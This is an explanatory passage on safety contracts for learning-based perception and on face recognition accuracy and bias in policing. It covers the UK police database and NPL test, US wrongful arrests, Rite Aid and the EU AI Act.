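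Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so braking must begin while the obstacle is more than 27 metres away. The car moves 2 metres between pictures. Unless it has already begun to brake, it therefore takes exactly one picture at a distance above 27 metres and no more than 29. The contract needs only one line:

if the true distance is above 27 metres and at most 29, the estimate is at most 35 metres

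At 29 metres, the network may overestimate by 6 metres. At 40 metres, it may miss the obstacle completely.

A network that always answered "0 metres" would also satisfy this contract, because the car would always brake and the safety rule permits a car that never moves. To rule this out, the engineer could add that the car must not brake for anything more than 60 metres away. The network would then have to give an estimate above 35 metres for any object beyond 60 metres. This gives the system a limit on each kind of error, as a face matcher has.

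Correctness can be checked here by arithmetic, but conformance covers every picture the camera could take of an obstacle at that distance, in any weather the contract includes, and nobody can list all of those. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof about the car's movement is exact, but data can support conformance only statistically, within the limits of the 3/n rule.

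*Refining Perception Contracts* also acknowledges that the method can look circular. The contract must cover the states the system can reach, but those states depend on the vision component. One way to avoid this circularity is to start with a generous set of states and prove that a system that satisfies the contract never leaves it.

A contract either permits or forbids each error. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) instead gives each error a risk that depends on the state in which it occurs. It replaces the vision part with a simple random model of its errors, calculates how much each error endangers the whole system, and uses these risks to train the network to avoid dangerous errors. In the braking example, overestimating the distance by 10 metres would carry almost no risk at 90 metres and a very high risk at 28.

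### The counterpart for faces

The braking rule works because it concerns a distance, which engineers can measure without the network. The obvious rule for a border gate, "the gate opens only for the passport's owner", still depends on identity. But a larger system can use evidence that the matcher lacks, such as a PIN, a fingerprint or proof that a suspect was elsewhere, and its designer can also decide what happens after an error.

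A phone lock comes closest to the braking example. Suppose the requirement is that a stranger who picks up the phone gets in by face with a probability of at most one in 100,000, and the phone demands a PIN after five failed attempts. Five attempts succeed with a probability of at most 5 × FMR, even if they aren't independent, so an FMR of one in 500,000 is enough. As in a contract, the permitted error of the recognition part follows from a requirement on the whole. (The FMR has to describe the people likely to pick up the phone, who may include the owner's brother.)

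The same calculation is harder for other uses:

| | Phone lock | Border gate | Police search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false match | Someone reads the owner's messages | Someone enters on another person's passport | An innocent person becomes a suspect |
| Cost of a missed match | The owner types a PIN | The traveller queues for an officer | Police lose a lead |
| Who checks the result | Nobody | An officer, usually only after a rejection | An operator, then an investigator |
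| Conditions the operator can enforce | Camera, distance, number of attempts | Camera, lighting, pose, retakes | Little beyond refusing a poor photograph and controlling who is in the gallery |

A person unlocking a phone or passing through a gate wants to be recognised and will usually look up and try again. Police working from a shop's camera footage can't ask the suspect to face the camera, so they have the least control over the input and rely most on people to catch the errors.

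The operator and the investigator catch more mistakes when they judge independently. Suppose 10% of searches for someone who isn't in the database return an innocent candidate for an operator to consider, the operator wrongly confirms one in ten of these candidates, and the investigator misses one in ten of the operator's mistakes. Then one such search in 1,000 makes an innocent person a suspect. If the investigator mostly trusts the operator and misses eight in ten of the mistakes, the figure rises to eight in 1,000.

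The reviewers also face unusually hard cases. A search of millions of photographs returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary pairs of strangers is a poor guide to their error rate on search results. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a human check is not sufficient by itself, both for this reason and because the algorithm is often more accurate than the reviewer.

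### The British police database

Britain's Police National Database shows how these choices work in practice. It went live in 2011 and added face search in 2013. Police compare a picture from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search algorithm. Results count as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator reviews the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for corroboration.

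The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published on 4 December, tested the algorithm in use, version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec. The laboratory (NPL) had photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't.

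With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were as follows (NPL reports the share of people found, from which the FNIR follows):

| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
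| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR for Black men was 0.4%, so almost all the false positives among Black subjects were for women. The 0.04% rate for white subjects probably reflects a single false positive, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is very uncertain, but NPL found the difference statistically significant.

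At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but a gap in missed matches appeared. The algorithm failed to return 13.1% of the Black subjects, 8.7% of the white subjects and 2.1% of the Asian subjects.

NPL points out that a false positive can harm people in the gallery, who may become suspects, but does no direct harm to the unknown person in the probe. Most of the candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for. NPL therefore also estimated who would be the top candidate in searches for people who aren't in the gallery, if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. By its arrest figures, Black women would be the subject of 1% of these searches and white men 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top candidates and white men 29%. Without a threshold, these shares were 4% and 47%. Part of the difference between each group's share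 of searches and its share of top candidates comes from the test gallery, which held as many Black women as white men.

### How much the test covers

NPL's photographs were much better than most CCTV images. The volunteers generally faced the camera, with about 200 pixels between their eyes. The police database is also roughly 100 times larger than the test gallery. If comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% against 180,000 photographs would become about 94% against 19 million. This calculation is often misleading, and blurred probes may score lower, which would reduce false positives, but police can't use NPL's table to determine their own false positive rate.

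The volunteers included one pair of identical twins. The algorithm never mistook one twin for the other, though their scores against each other were as high as those of genuine pairs. NPL excluded these comparisons from the false positive rates.

It also left out the operators. Its report covers only the algorithm's results and treats any reduction in bias from human review as out of scope. The Home Office nevertheless relies on that review. The Home Office summary states that manual safeguards reduce the risk of police investigating the wrong person, but gives no measurement of how often operators reject a false candidate.

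### A threshold raised and lowered

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the test came out. Wilding and Boffey draw on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that an NPL review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

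The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

That fall doesn't show how many offenders the police stopped finding, since the lost matches could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. On NPL's clear photographs, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven in 100 of the people who were there to be found, and the loss on poor images could be much greater. To find out, forces would have needed to count how many potential matches led to a confirmed identification at each setting. A Scottish count suggests that few do. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2%, though these include searches of a separate database of child abuse images.

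The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the chance of returning the right person, when that person is in the gallery, is over 99% "at the operational setting". In NPL's results, the chance was only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the operational setting was probably 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are wide.

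The police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, criticised the secrecy. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that the ICO hadn't been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, thought police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

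Newer software might have avoided some of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women over 65, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024.

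### The replacement and the events of 2026

NPL also tested the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office has chosen as the replacement. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had changed this to "without bias".

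The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which depends partly on the size of the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm had a false positive identification rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white subjects, but NPL judged the variation too small to be significant. With ten times as many volunteers, the same rates might have shown a significant difference. A limit on the size of the gap would be a firmer requirement, and the test would need enough volunteers to show that the system meets it.

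The replacement was due for operational testing in early 2026. The Home Office now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

Meanwhile, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures come from the police inspectorate, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces didn't always record their searches, and some kept custody photographs they should have deleted. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

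The inspectors found that officers did not always follow the procedure, and that missing records make it impossible to check some cases. This bears on the Home Office's defence, because when it asked for the inspection it expressed confidence that training and procedure protected the public.

At least one force, Essex Police, acted on a warning. It paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

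On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police use of facial recognition. The government plans an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force, a code of practice, and a requirement for rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The announcement sets no maximum error rate. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether each application works and how national technical standards would emerge.

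### When human review fails

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Undocumented cases would add to that number. The details show several ways in which a human check can fail:

- Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault. The probe was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no corroborating evidence. A rule on image quality should have stopped the search, and a rule on corroboration should have stopped the arrest.
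- Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. The evidence that could have cleared her already existed.
- A grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Checking where she had been might have prevented the arrest.

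None of these checks requires skill at comparing faces. Each uses information from outside the two photographs, so it is a better safeguard than a second comparison of the photographs.

Some police officers have tried to confirm a match by showing it to a witness, sometimes with remarks that encouraged the witness to agree. This is weak confirmation even without such remarks. The algorithm picked the candidate for looking like the person in the picture, so even an innocent candidate will probably look like the person the witness saw.

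These cases suggest a requirement on the whole investigation:

for every arrest after a face search: the file already contains evidence against the suspect that does not depend on resemblance, and no unresolved evidence that rules the suspect out

Software could check that an officer had filled in the relevant entries before the arrest, but not whether the evidence was good. The rule would also depend on complete records, which the British inspectors did not find.

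From 2012 to 2020, staff at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, acted on face recognition matches without investigating them first. When the system flagged customers as suspected shoplifters, staff confronted them, sometimes threw them out and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation blames poor training and low-quality photographs as well as bad matches, and notes that the company had placed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators later banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing inadequate safeguards before deployment and higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

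A shop assistant who gets a brief alert as a customer is walking away has little chance to gather independent evidence. At Rite Aid, the employees responding to alerts mostly carried out the system's decisions. A designer who relies on human review therefore has to specify how much time, information and authority the reviewer gets.

### What the law requires instead of a formal property

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes remote biometric identification, which includes police searches of CCTV faces, as high-risk. It excludes from that class systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as phone locks and passport gates. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify an error measure, but providers must state their system's accuracy, and the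 measures they used, in its instructions.

A provider could therefore report an FNIR on clear portraits, but a buyer would still need to know the threshold, the gallery size and the kind of photograph. Technical standards are supposed to specify such details, and a system that meets the official standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

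The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. For uses such as biometric identification, the delay would last until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The Act sets more exact requirements for people than for accuracy. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. An auditor can check from a log that two people approved a match before an arrest, but it is much harder to establish whether the second person compared the faces or simply trusted the first.
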